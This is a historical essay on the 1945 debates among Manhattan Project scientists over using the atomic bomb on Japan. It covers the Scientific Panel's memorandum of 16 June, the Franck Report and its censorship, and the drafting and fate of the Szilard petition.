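The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History attributes the Panel to the four men's expertise and to a wish to appease scientists whose discontent was expressed in the Franck Report and the Szilard petition. Neither document can have prompted the Panel, which was already at work on 31 May. Franck's committee finished its report, which opposed a surprise attack on Japan, on 11 June, and Szilard dated the final version of his petition 17 July.

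Scientists at the Met Lab were discontented well before June, so a wish to calm them could still have played some part. Officials cared what the laboratories heard. They told the Panel's four members that they could "feel free to tell their people" about the committee, and that the Panel was completely free to present its views on any aspect of the subject. Gosling calls the Panel the connection between the scientists and the policy makers, and says that Compton believed in a high level of participation. If anyone had hoped that the Panel would keep the Met Lab quiet, it had the opposite effect, because Compton's briefing there on 2 June set off the burst of activity that produced the Franck Report within two weeks.

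Most of the work officials wanted from the Panel concerned research. On 19 July the Interim Committee (1945) considered a memorandum in which Bush, in consultation with Conant, asked the four to study the future programme of research and development in some detail. After the war they wrote to Stimson about the prospects for better weapons. This work fits the Interim Committee's official task, and it suggests that the Panel's most likely purpose was to give technical and post-war advice. The Panel gave its opinion on the first use of the bomb separately, in June, at Stimson's request.

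### The memorandum of 16 June

The Panel's answer was little more than a page long, and Oppenheimer signed it for all four members. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) began with two aims, without ranking them. They wrote that the first use of the bomb should promote "a satisfactory adjustment of our international relations", and that they had an obligation to help save American lives in the war with Japan.

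They first recommended that, before using the weapon, the United States should tell Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, that the work was well advanced and that bombs might be ready during the war. It should also welcome suggestions for cooperation. This went well beyond the committee's advice, which Stimson had reported to Truman ten days earlier, to keep the bomb secret until the Army had dropped it on Japan.

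The Panel reported that its scientific colleagues were "not unanimous" about using the bomb. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, because they hoped to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them now would weaken America's position in later negotiations. Others stressed the American lives that immediate military use could save. They cared more about preventing war in general than about getting rid of one weapon, and thought that using the bomb would improve international prospects. The Panel was "closer to these latter views". It could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

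Stimson could not have learned from the Panel's memorandum how many scientists held each view, or how strongly. The Panel did not name the Franck Report, though Compton had sent it to Stimson on 12 June with his own doubts attached, and it mentioned the critics' fear about future negotiations in only one clause. But the Panel did record the disagreement, which a memorandum meant only to please would have left out.

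The statement about demonstrations combines a technical judgement and a political one in a single sentence. Physicists were qualified to judge whether a bomb would work and how it would look from ten miles away. But whether the sight would make the Japanese government surrender was a question about Japanese politics, on which the four knew no more than many other people. An official could easily read the whole sentence as a technical finding.

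In the last paragraph, the one people remember, the Panel wrote that on these general questions "we, as scientific men, have no proprietary rights". Its members said they were among the few citizens who had been able to think carefully about the problems over the past few years, but had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military ones.

A proprietary right is an owner's right, like the one Szilard's patents had given him to bargain with. The Panel renounced any such claim for scientists in general. Scientists could also have asked for authority on the ground that they understood the consequences better than anyone else, but the Panel gave up that claim too when it said they had no special competence.

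The Panel's members kept the standing of well-informed citizens, which is enough for giving advice. They could tell the government what it ought to do and deny any right to stop it without contradicting themselves, as a doctor does with a patient who refuses treatment. Their disclaimer was awkward, though, because it applied equally to the scientists who disagreed with them. If physicists had no special claim to be heard on policy, Franck's committee had none either, yet the Panel's own view had already reached Stimson.

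The four had no particular knowledge of Japan or of diplomacy, and they admitted it, perhaps simply out of modesty. But they also opened by proposing talks with three more governments and wrote that there was no acceptable alternative, which people who are truly unsure of their competence do not usually do.

Principle explains more, since Oppenheimer had been telling his staff at Los Alamos that policy was a matter for the political authorities. The Target Committee, meeting in his office, had left the decision about bombing the Emperor's palace to others for the same reason. This position has much to recommend it in a democracy. Nobody had elected the physicists, and a few men claiming control over a weapon because they had built it would have set an alarming precedent. But the principle only covers who should decide. It is not a reason to go along with the decision, and a scientist who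 held it could just as consistently have written a memorandum in favour of a demonstration.

The evidence for self-interest is circumstantial. All four ran large parts of the project and would want a hand in the research that followed it. Within five weeks the Interim Committee was considering a request for their advice on that research. If the Panel had challenged the bomb's use, officials might have stopped consulting it. But the four had also advised Stimson to approach the Russians before the attack, which he had not asked the scientists to endorse, and no document in Burr's collection shows any of them calculating what he would gain by agreeing. Principle seems the best explanation for the paragraph about rights, though it required little sacrifice in June 1945, because the scientists had lost any authority over the bomb by the end of 1941 and the government had never offered them the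 rights the Panel disclaimed.

### What happened to the advice

The Interim Committee sided with the Panel on 21 June. It reaffirmed that the Army should use the bomb at the "earliest opportunity" and against an urban and industrial target. It also recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the project at the coming Allied conference at Potsdam, a change from its position at the beginning of the month. Scientists on both sides of the argument over a demonstration had advised telling the Russians about the bomb before using it, and this probably contributed to the change.

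The Panel had wanted to ask other governments for suggestions, but little of that idea survived the next four weeks. Stimson told British and Canadian officials on 4 July that he had advised Truman to watch the atmosphere at Potsdam (Bundy and Makins, 1945, *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*). If the talks were frank, Truman might mention that work on atomic fission was going well and that an attempt to use a weapon would follow shortly. If Stalin pressed for more, Truman might decline to go further. At Potsdam, Truman only hinted at the bomb's existence and did not ask for suggestions.

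The Interim Committee's only recorded dissenter was Ralph Bard, who was the Under Secretary of the Navy, not a scientist. He was on the committee when it agreed on an attack without warning. In *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb*, Bard (1945) told Stimson on 27 June that he had felt uneasy about this ever since he first heard of the programme. He wanted to give Japan two or three days' warning, partly because of America's position as "a great humanitarian nation". He also suspected that the Japanese government was looking for an opportunity to surrender. He suggested that after the Allied conference, American emissaries could meet Japanese representatives somewhere on the China coast, tell them about Russia's position and atomic power, and offer whatever assurances the President was willing to give about the Emperor.

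Bard thought that nobody in the country could estimate the chances of this working with much authority, and he concluded, "The only way to find out is to try it out." The Panel had faced the same uncertainty eleven days earlier. It had dismissed demonstrations because it could think of none likely to succeed, whereas Bard thought a small chance worth taking when there was so little to lose. That last judgment is open to question, since a warning might have endangered an aircrew or prisoners of war, a risk he did not discuss.

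Bard sat on the committee, but his proposal was not adopted. Harrison forwarded the memorandum to Stimson the next day. Gar Alperovitz, a historian critical of the bombing, cites evidence that Bard also put his proposal to Truman, who said he had already looked into a warning. According to Burr, Bernstein replies that Bard later denied any such meeting and that the White House appointment logs support his denial.

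Unlike the American scientists, the British government had a veto. Under the Quebec agreement of 1943, neither country would use the bomb against a third party without the other's consent. At the 4 July meeting in the Pentagon, Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson announced that his government concurred in the use of the weapon against Japan, and the committee "took note". Two weeks earlier, the Interim Committee had recommended that the United States get rid of the consent clause.

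Three weeks later, on 25 July, General Thomas Handy signed the order as acting Army Chief of Staff, with the approval of Stimson and Marshall. Groves had written it, as Gosling notes. *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945* (Handy, 1945) required the bomber group to drop its first "special bomb" on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed visual bombing. "Additional bombs" would follow on the same cities "as soon as made ready by the project staff". The order did not mention war plants or workers' homes. It also did not provide for a pause after the first bomb to see whether Japan would surrender, so stopping would have taken a new order.

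The insistence on visual bombing dated from the May meeting at Los Alamos, where the scientists and officers had preferred to wait for clear skies rather than aim by radar. Hiroshima and Kokura had been on the Target Committee's list since that meeting. The scientists' technical advice therefore reached the crews largely unchanged.

### Did Truman decide?

Historians disagree about how much was left for Truman to decide. Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin hold that he made "a real decision", choosing between various forms of diplomacy and warfare. Bernstein finds that Truman inherited from Roosevelt's administration the assumption that the Army would and should use the bomb, and never questioned it. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, calls Truman's decision "a decision not to override previous plans".

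The surviving records on the use of the bomb itself fit Bernstein and Norris better. The minutes of Truman's 18 June meeting with his military chiefs on the plans for invading Japan contain only a passing reference to "certain other matters", which may have meant the bomb. McCloy later recalled proposing that the United States let Japan keep its Emperor and, if that failed, disclose the bomb before using it. In another account, he asked why they should not use the bomb. Arthur Compton remembered that from the beginning its use had seemed "a foregone conclusion". Stimson (1947), in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, wrote that the aim throughout the war had been to build the weapon first and to use it. He was defending the bombing against public criticism, which is a reason for caution, although one might have expected him to emphasise how carefully the President had weighed the alternatives.

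Alperovitz's argument is stronger on the surrender terms. Officials argued for weeks over whether to promise that Japan could keep its Emperor. A draft that reached Truman contained such a promise, but Byrnes wanted it removed. Here Truman had alternatives and chose among them, whatever part the bomb played in his choice. At Potsdam, he also agreed to Stimson's request to keep Kyoto off the target list.

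If Truman was making a real choice, an adviser who wanted to influence it needed access to him and a good argument before he left for Potsdam. In that case the Panel's memorandum mattered a good deal, because officials would naturally ask physicists about a demonstration, and these four had just advised against one. If they had split two against two, Stimson would at least have had to reconsider the question.

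On Norris's view, advice could make much less difference in the summer of 1945, because the plan would go ahead unless Truman stopped it. Critics had to persuade him to intervene, while anyone who supported the plan or was undecided did not need to act. Advice would have mattered more in 1943 and 1944, when the assumptions about targets were taking shape. The scientists closest to those assumptions were then at Los Alamos, working on the bomb's delivery.

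Even on Alperovitz's view, better access might not have been enough. Joseph Grew, the acting Secretary of State, had been ambassador in Tokyo and was well qualified to advise on the Emperor's future. On 13 June he wrote directly to Truman that failing to clarify it would prolong the war and lead to many deaths. The declaration that Truman issued at Potsdam on 26 July still contained no promise about the Emperor.

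## What did the Franck Report argue, and was it right?

Seven members of the Met Lab finished *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), sixteen pages of objections, just before the Scientific Panel told Stimson in June 1945 that scientists were "not unanimous" about using the bomb. The seven advised against attacking Japan without warning because they expected this to set off an arms race that would leave every American city in danger. They wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb to other countries first, in an uninhabited place. They predicted quite accurately how soon another country would have a bomb, but they had weaker grounds for hoping that a demonstration might prevent the race.

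### A week in June

The seven wrote in a hurry, after Arthur Compton briefed the Met Lab on 2 June about the Interim Committee. Accounts differ on how much he told them. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*, he reported the committee's conclusions, and the laboratory decided to produce a "second opinion". Byers thinks he told senior staff that the committee existed but not that it would advise using the bomb at once. She doubts that Compton didn't know what it would advise, since his brother Karl was a member.

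The report's wording fits Byers's version better. Franck's group discussed an unannounced attack as "one possible way" of revealing the weapon, and hoped that Stimson had set up his committee because the government had grasped the problem. They wrote as if the question were still open, ten days after the Interim Committee had agreed on its answer, though they may simply have been tactful.

They had been preparing for longer than a week. Younger scientists at the Met Lab had started their own discussions in 1944, although the Army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes. Byers recounts that they got round the order by booking a small room with a large anteroom, where the people "waiting" held their own meeting.

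Franck formed his committee on 4 June. The other members were Szilard, the physicists Donald Hughes and Joyce Stearns, the chemists Rabinowitch and Seaborg, and J. J. Nickson, a physician. Stearns had helped the Target Committee choose its cities, so he knew a good deal that the rules forbade him to tell the other six. Rabinowitch drafted the report and later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan.

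The members of Franck's committee felt a duty to offer suggestions because they saw themselves as a small group of citizens who happened to know of a danger that the rest of mankind did not. They did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on policy. Nor did they claim that building the bomb gave them a right to help determine its use, although the Department of Energy writes that the project's scientists thought it did. Five days later, the Scientific Panel was similarly modest about its authority but gave the opposite advice.

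### The case for readers who believed in control

Their main argument has six steps.

1. The United States cannot keep the science secret for more than a few years. British scientists already knew most of it, French ones could catch up quickly, and Soviet physicists had understood the essentials in 1940. After the war the project's own staff would scatter to universities and continue with related work.
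2. It cannot corner the raw materials either. Western powers controlled the largest known uranium deposits, but the old mines in Czechoslovakia were outside their reach, and the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the world's land, would probably find ore of its own.
3. A larger stockpile does not make a country safe. An enemy who fears being outgunned has a reason to strike first, and he could hide bombs in American cities in advance and explode them all together.
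4. Protection therefore has to come from an international agreement, backed by real controls and not just signatures.
5. Every great power has reason to want such an agreement, since none of them wants to lose its cities. Only a lack of mutual trust stands in the way.
6. A surprise attack on Japan would destroy that trust. Other countries would hardly believe that a nation which had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it now wanted to abolish it.

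The Franck Report concluded that the United States should explode a bomb "on the desert or a barren island" in front of representatives of the United Nations, which then meant the alliance against Germany and Japan. America could then say that it had such a weapon but had not used it in war, and offer to give it up if others accepted supervision.

The committee knew of one alternative to an agreement, which was to disperse the population and industry of the United States so widely that an attack would not be worth making. They estimated that ten tons of nuclear explosive could wreck at least 500 square miles. In 1945 an attacker could easily have picked a hundred blocks of five square miles whose loss would stagger the country. The committee thought Americans could spread out over six million square miles until no such targets remained, though the country had only about 3.6 million, even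 with Alaska. They acknowledged that dispersal would be difficult, and included it to show what the country might have to do without an agreement.

The fifth step carries most of the weight, and seven scientists in Chicago had no special knowledge of what Stalin wanted.

### The case for readers who did not

The Franck Report argued that the United States had even more reason to hold back from using the bomb on Japan if international control was hopeless. An arms race would then be coming anyway, and the United States should delay its start for as long as possible, because it was ahead and could use the time to extend its lead.

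The Franck Report said the project had completed only the first and most laborious stage of production. A second stage would turn common uranium and thorium (a metal that can also yield bomb material) into explosive on a large scale, giving the United States a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Until then, the report argued, it was better to leave other governments unsure whether a bomb would work, and an attack on Japan would show them that it did.

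The Franck Report accepted that a demonstration of the bomb, like its use on Japan, would start an arms race. It therefore favored a demonstration if international control seemed achievable, and secrecy if it did not. In either case, it opposed dropping the bomb on Japan that summer. The report added that delay could be a mistake if Congress would not fund further work without seeing a result, because enough might leak out to start the race while American research stood still.

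In arguing for delay, the Franck Report assumed that rivals would not start serious work on a bomb until the Americans revealed theirs. But the Soviet Union already had a bomb project, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was passing it the design of the plutonium bomb. Keeping the bomb secret would have gained less time than the committee hoped, though it might still have gained some, since Stalin made the Soviet project an urgent national priority only after Hiroshima.

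### How far did they oppose using the bomb?

The Franck committee wrote that after a demonstration "the weapon could be used against Japan" if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps following an ultimatum to Japan to surrender or at least evacuate the target area. The committee reasoned that other nations would then share the responsibility. *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan* (Kutchesfahani, 2020) omits this and describes the report as most people remember it, as advice not to use the bomb as a weapon against the Japanese.

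Kirstein emphasises this passage in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb* (also known as "False Dissenters"). He argues that the Chicago scientists wanted to influence how the government used the bomb, not whether it did, and that they favoured a demonstration for tactical rather than ethical reasons. He notes that they did not propose softening the surrender terms offered to Japan. He also shows how the misunderstanding spread. Compton summarised the report for Washington without mentioning its conditions, and several later document collections printed it without the conditional passages.

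Kirstein is right about the text, but "false" is too strong. Before using the bomb under the report's terms, the government would have had to offer to renounce it, reveal its most secret weapon to more than twenty allies, including the Soviet Union, get their consent, and win over public opinion at home. It is hard to imagine the government meeting those conditions during the war. Franck's committee plainly disagreed with both parts of the Interim Committee's recommendation, which was to attack as soon as possible and without warning.

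The Franck Report's use of tactical arguments doesn't mean its authors had no moral objections. They were writing for the War Department, and said that part of their case held "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations", as people do when they expect such considerations to carry little weight. Elsewhere they called the bomb an "indiscriminate method of wholesale destruction of civilian life".

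Szilard later thought the demonstration was a side issue. In a 1960 interview that Byers quotes, he said it was "just as immoral" to end a war by threatening violence as by using it, and that the United States should have negotiated.

### Delivery

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left the report with one of Stimson's assistants.

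In a covering note, Compton criticized the Franck Report for ignoring the lives that using the bomb would save. He also said it overlooked that, if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next one would be like. The first criticism was unfair, because the Franck Report twice mentions saving American lives and argues that other considerations might outweigh it. But it does not try to estimate how many lives would be saved, which is a real gap in a paper that asked the government to prolong the war if necessary.

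Byers thinks Compton meant to blunt the report's effect. Burr notes more mildly that Compton raised doubts but urged Stimson to study the report. Compton also assured Stimson that the Scientific Panel would consider the matter and reply within days.

Nobody knows whether Stimson ever read the report. Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) write in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* that he responded to it by asking the Panel for its opinion. But Compton had already promised that opinion in his covering note, so the request probably did not depend on Stimson having read the report. The first summary that certainly went to him came from his assistant Harrison on 26 June, five days after the Interim Committee had reaffirmed its advice. Harrison described the scientists as rejecting use "against any enemy country at this time". The conditions were missing again, which removed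 the chance that Stimson would see the proposal as something he could adapt.

Von Hippel and Yoshida point out that the Panel considered only whether a demonstration would end the war, whereas Franck's committee wanted to impress the allied governments and prepare the way for arms control. Nobody in authority responded to what the Chicago scientists had actually proposed, and Rabinowitch remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

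### Censorship and publication

In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify the report. By then he was editing the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which he and other Chicago scientists had founded after the war, and they were campaigning to influence the coming law on atomic energy. The Army agreed, on condition that he make eight changes. Wellerstein (2012) identified the changes in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*.

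Three of the changes had some technical content. Two removed references to thorium, whose importance was probably secret because Groves had been quietly trying to buy up the world's supply. In the third, the censor changed the description of a bomb from "a million times" more destructive than a German rocket to a thousand times, probably because the larger figure hinted at the hydrogen bomb.

The other changes protected no technical secret. The censor struck out the statements that the way the weapon first became known was "of great, perhaps fateful importance" and that a surprise attack might destroy all chance of an agreement. He also cut the closing appeal to treat the bomb as a matter of long-range policy. The Franck Report had said that "military tacticians alone" should not take the decision, and he changed the phrase so that it no longer referred to people.

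Wellerstein couldn't read one sentence in the report at first, because someone had inked it out and typed over it with rows of x's. In 2014 he found an original in the National Archives and was able to read it. The scientists had feared that early, unannounced use might cause other nations to "regard us as a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein is not completely sure of the word "nascent".

The *Bulletin* published the censored text on 1 May 1946, nine months after Hiroshima. American readers could now see the recommendation against a surprise attack, but censors had removed some of the plainest reasons for it.

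### The forecasts

The committee thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. Few official estimates were as accurate. The industrialists' range of three to ten years was much wider, and as late as March 1946 a committee that included Bush, Conant and Groves doubted whether any country besides Britain and Canada could build a bomb within five years.

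The scientists were also right that the United States could not count on keeping uranium from the Soviet Union. According to Wellerstein, Groves put more faith in controlling ore than in secrecy, but Soviet engineers found enough uranium, some of it in the Czechoslovak mines that the report had mentioned.

The Franck Report was less accurate about how long a rival would take to draw even, which it put at eight to ten years if America kept working hard. In 1955 the Soviet Union still had only a small fraction of the American stockpile, and it did not catch up in numbers until the 1970s. It came closer to the report's timetable in the kind of weapon it could build, testing a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the United States.

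The Franck committee badly underestimated the power of the bombs. It expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT only "ten years hence", using 20 kilograms of material, 6 per cent of which would undergo fission. Seven weeks earlier, Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, had put the bombs then being built at 5,000 to 20,000 tons. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15,000 tons and the Nagasaki bomb about 21,000. The committee thought a 20,000-ton bomb would destroy about three square miles, which was reasonable for a single blast, but the fires at Hiroshima burned out more than four.

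The Franck Committee mistakenly expected the first bombs to be small and inefficient, so it doubted that they could break Japan's will to fight. Los Alamos had better figures, but compartmentalization probably kept most of the committee from seeing them, and so weakened the argument it sent to Washington.

The third step of the Franck Report's argument is harder to judge. It held that a large stockpile could not protect a country, because a surprise attack would destroy its cities and leave it struggling to strike back. The United States and the Soviet Union later built forces that could survive such an attack, eventually including missiles on submarines, and no nuclear power has used the weapon against another. Supporters of deterrence think these forces are the reason. Kutchesfahani, writing as she imagines Rabinowitch would have in 2020, rejects this view and points to nine states with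 nearly 14,000 weapons. Eighty years without a nuclear war is fair evidence that a stockpile can protect a country for a time, but it cannot show how long the protection will last.

### The attempt at international control

By the end of 1945 the American government had adopted much of the committee's reasoning. In a joint declaration that November, the United States, Britain and Canada accepted that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no nation could keep a monopoly of them. The State Department then asked five consultants for a plan, which they completed in under two months. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State who supervised the work, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

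Franck's committee had suggested two methods of control. An international board could ration uranium ore, with agents stationed at the mines, or it could let countries produce freely and keep account of every pound of uranium. Both methods left the plants under national control. Acheson's committee saw little hope in an agency with merely "police-like powers" over national programmes. The committee's consultants wanted an international authority to carry out the dangerous work itself, from mining to the production of explosives, and to leave the rest to nations and private firms. The United States would disclose what it knew in stages, ending with how to build the bomb. The consultants left open when the United States would have to stop making bombs.

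Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added penalties for violators and barred any country from vetoing them. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and the existing American bombs destroyed before any system of control was set up. Neither side gave way, and the talks failed.

The committee correctly predicted that international control would fail after a surprise attack, but the attack may not have caused the failure. The Soviet government objected to foreign control over its industry and to an American monopoly with no fixed end date, and it would have had both objections without the bombing of Hiroshima. Von Hippel and Yoshida think that, given Stalin's paranoia, even a demonstration of the bomb and an offer of international control might not have prevented the arms race.

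The historian Martin Sherwin, whom Burr cites, observes that Franck's committee and its opponents in the government both expected an attack on Japan to shock the Russians. Some of Truman's advisers thought the shock would make Moscow easier to deal with, whereas the committee thought it would make agreement impossible. The events of 1946 do not support the advisers' hope, but they also do not show whether the committee's alternative would have worked.

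### Would a demonstration have worked?

Most of the practical objections that officials raised over lunch on 31 May applied only to a demonstration over Japan. Japan could not have shot down an aircraft over an American desert or moved prisoners of war there. A dud would still have embarrassed the United States in front of its allies. But five weeks after the report, the Army exploded a plutonium bomb on a tower in New Mexico. The test was in effect the demonstration the committee had proposed, but without the invited observers.

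A demonstration meant to end the war had to impress people in Tokyo, and von Hippel and Yoshida consider two ways to do this. The first is a night explosion over Tokyo Bay, which is about 15 kilometres across, wide enough to spare the land but perhaps not all the fishing boats. The fireball would have been brightest about a second and a half after detonation and faded to a tenth of that brightness within eight seconds. Few officials would have been looking, those who were might have been blinded, and no visible trace of the explosion would have remained in the morning.

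Von Hippel and Yoshida see more promise in exploding the bomb over forested mountains within 50 kilometres of Tokyo. People in the capital would have seen the flash, and ministers could have gone to inspect a circle of burned and flattened trees three kilometres across. Hiroshima was 700 kilometres away and Nagasaki 950, so news of their destruction reached Tokyo through the army, which played it down. Army leaders reportedly told the cabinet that the Hiroshima explosion might have come from a conventional bomb, and advised the public that white cloth would protect them from the flash. A wrecked forest nearby would have been harder to explain away, and von Hippel and Yoshida conclude that it might "possibly" have had as much effect as the destruction of the two cities.

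That claim is rightly cautious, because historians still dispute whether the atomic bombs or the Soviet declaration of war did more to bring about the surrender. If destroying two cities may not have been enough, a demonstration over a forest might have achieved very little. More people would also have died in the fighting and ordinary bombing while the United States waited for an answer. But the invasion was not due until 1 November, and another plutonium bomb would have been ready in the second half of August, so the Army would still have had a weapon if a demonstration had failed.

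Compton's second criticism has held up better than his first. Von Hippel and Yoshida, who are sympathetic to Franck's committee, doubt that a demonstration would have created as strong a taboo against nuclear weapons as the sight of what the bombs did to people. The committee's own comparison with poison gas supports that doubt. It noted that the United States had large stocks of gas and did not use them, and that the public would disapprove if it did. But Americans in 1945 knew what gas did because armies had used it on a huge scale in the First World War.

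If this is right, the bombing may have made later leaders more careful, but it did terrible harm to people who had no part in the lesson. That effect is also a poor justification for the government's July order, which allowed for bombing more than one city, because destroying one would have been enough to warn the world.

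## What did the Szilard petition ask, and why did Truman not see it?

In July 1945, with the Franck Report unanswered, Leo Szilard collected signatures at the Met Lab for a petition to Truman. In the final version, the signers asked the President not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Szilard handed the petition in on 19 July. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, and officials there filed it instead of sending it to the White House.

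### The visit to Byrnes

Szilard had not always opposed using the bomb. In January 1944, according to the Department of Energy, he urged Vannevar Bush to speed up the work, arguing that unless atomic weapons were used in the present war, the public would not understand their power or make the sacrifices peace required. By March 1945 Germany was collapsing, and Szilard wrote a long memorandum explaining how exposed the United States would be to atomic attack and why it needed international control of atomic weapons. Einstein gave him another letter of introduction to Roosevelt. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History recounts that Szilard arranged to see Eleanor Roosevelt, hoping she would pass his views to her husband, but the President died before the meeting.

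Szilard tried again with Truman. According to a Stanford University chronology, he went to the White House on 25 May, where the appointments secretary, Matthew Connelly, sent him to James Byrnes in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Byrnes held no public office that month, but he was Truman's representative on the Interim Committee. Szilard took the chemist Harold Urey with him.

The meeting went badly. The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* describes Byrnes as concerned with Congress and Stalin. Szilard later recalled Byrnes saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for its money, and that showing the bomb would make Russia more manageable in Europe. Byrnes flatly refused to share the memorandum with Truman, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Within a week of Szilard's visit to the White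 House, the committee recommended dropping the bomb without warning.

Szilard had got results more easily five years earlier. In the spring of 1940, when government money for the chain-reaction work was late, he drafted a letter for Einstein warning the White House that Szilard would publish a paper on how to make a chain reaction in uranium unless the funds came. The Nuclear World calls this "political blackmail", and the money soon arrived. In 1945 he had no comparable threat, because the Army owned the plants, the bombs were nearly ready, and publishing anything would have been a crime.

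### The two versions

Around the beginning of July, the project suddenly stopped telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos, and Szilard guessed that a test was close. *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, a memoir by Gest, a microbiologist who worked at Oak Ridge as a young man, includes Szilard's recollections. Szilard no longer thought he could talk the government out of bombing Japanese cities, but he wanted the scientists to go on record against it on moral grounds.

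*Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), dated 3 July, asked Truman to rule out any use of atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". It called the bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and noted that American aircraft were already bombing Japanese cities by methods that Americans had condemned a few years earlier, when Germany used them on England. Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed it.

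Some of their colleagues objected to the wording, and Szilard rewrote it. A copy dated 14 July in the National Archives, *Petition from Leo Szilard and Other Scientists to President Harry S. Truman* (1945), opens the same way as the final text. In the 17 July version, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had made the terms for Japan public "in detail" and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. If that happened, Szilard asked him to weigh the petition and "all the other moral responsibilities which are involved" in deciding whether to use it.

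Szilard requested a ban in the 3 July version, but its body already contained the words "at least not unless", followed by the same idea about publishing terms. He wrote there only that the United States might have to re-examine its position if Japan refused. In the 17 July version, he moved the condition into the request itself and wrote that the country might "find itself forced to resort to the use of atomic bombs" if Japan refused.

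The rewriting gained eleven signatures and gave Truman something he could agree to without giving up the weapon. Szilard also added two paragraphs on the future that even an official unmoved by Japanese deaths might have cared about. In them he warned that rival powers with atomic bombs would leave American cities in danger of "sudden annihilation" and that the American lead carried an "obligation of restraint".

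In return Szilard cut the bluntest sentences, including the one about annihilating cities and the comparison with German bombing. In the 3 July version he had conceded that "the destruction of Japanese cities" might be an effective method of warfare, and he now replaced that phrase with "attacks by atomic bombs". The changes also took two weeks. Truman left Washington for the Potsdam conference on 6 July, so the earlier version might just have reached him before he left if it had been sent at once.

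The new condition proved easy to meet, at least formally. On 26 July the Allies published terms for Japan in the Potsdam Declaration, including a promise that disarmed soldiers could go home to peaceful lives, and two days later the Japanese prime minister publicly dismissed it. Truman could have claimed that he had done what the petitioners asked. They could have replied that the terms were not given "in detail" because the declaration did not mention the Emperor, but the petition had not mentioned him either. It also had not asked for a demonstration, or for any warning to Japan that a new weapon existed.

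### Who signed

All seventy signers of the 17 July version, including Szilard, worked at the Met Lab. Scientists at Oak Ridge signed a different text, though some encyclopedias place some of the seventy there. Gene Dannen published the Chicago signers' names from the National Archives and added their job titles from lists in the same file.

The signers ranged from Walter Bartky, an assistant director of the laboratory, to a technician and a "computer", which then meant a person who did calculations. They included Eugene Wigner and the chemist Robert Mulliken, who both later won Nobel Prizes. Twenty were research assistants or junior chemists and physicists, about a dozen worked in biology or health, and two were soldiers with scientific training. At least ten were women. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson signed.

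Other counts differ a little. Another transcription of Szilard's petition lists 68 signers, and Gest counted 67 in Chicago. The signatures are spread over several identical sheets, and the same file contains other versions of the petition. One version, dated 13 July, has 18 names. Gest added these to the signatures on the Chicago and Oak Ridge petitions and got a total of about 152.

That is a tiny fraction of the project's workforce, but most employees could not have signed. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History points out that compartmentalization left only a small number of people at each site who knew enough to consider the petition. Szilard wrote that because the public did not know there was a choice to make, those who did know had a greater responsibility to declare their opinion.

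### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

Szilard made that argument in a letter he sent with the 3 July version to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. Szilard (1945) admitted in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* that the chance of influencing events might be small. He noted that many Americans blamed individual Germans for not protesting against their government's crimes, although protesting would have put those Germans' lives at risk. He thought the project's scientists would risk only the displeasure of the people in charge.

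Wigner took the petition to Oak Ridge, where scientists at the Clinton Laboratories research site wrote their own version. At least 67 people signed it, including Gest. The signers said that the weapon's power placed "a special moral obligation" on the United States, and that before using it "without restriction", the government should describe and demonstrate it and give the Japanese time to consider what refusing to surrender would mean. Unlike Szilard's petition, the Oak Ridge version asked for a demonstration but did not ask for the surrender terms to be published.

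More people might have signed if the Army had not stopped the Chicago petition from circulating at Oak Ridge. Officers argued that it endangered security by implying that the project had a usable weapon. A few scientists wrote counter-petitions in favour of using the bomb. Compton later quoted one saying that men risking their lives for the country were entitled to the weapons it had built.

The petition hardly circulated at Los Alamos. Szilard had asked Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, to collect signatures, but Teller declined in a letter dated 4 July. In *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request*, Teller (1945) wrote that he had no hope of clearing his conscience and had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. He would quit if Szilard convinced him that the moral objections were valid, but he did not think he would start protesting. He doubted that anyone could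 outlaw a single weapon. He hoped that people would give up war once they knew the facts, and for this purpose "actual combat use might even be the best thing".

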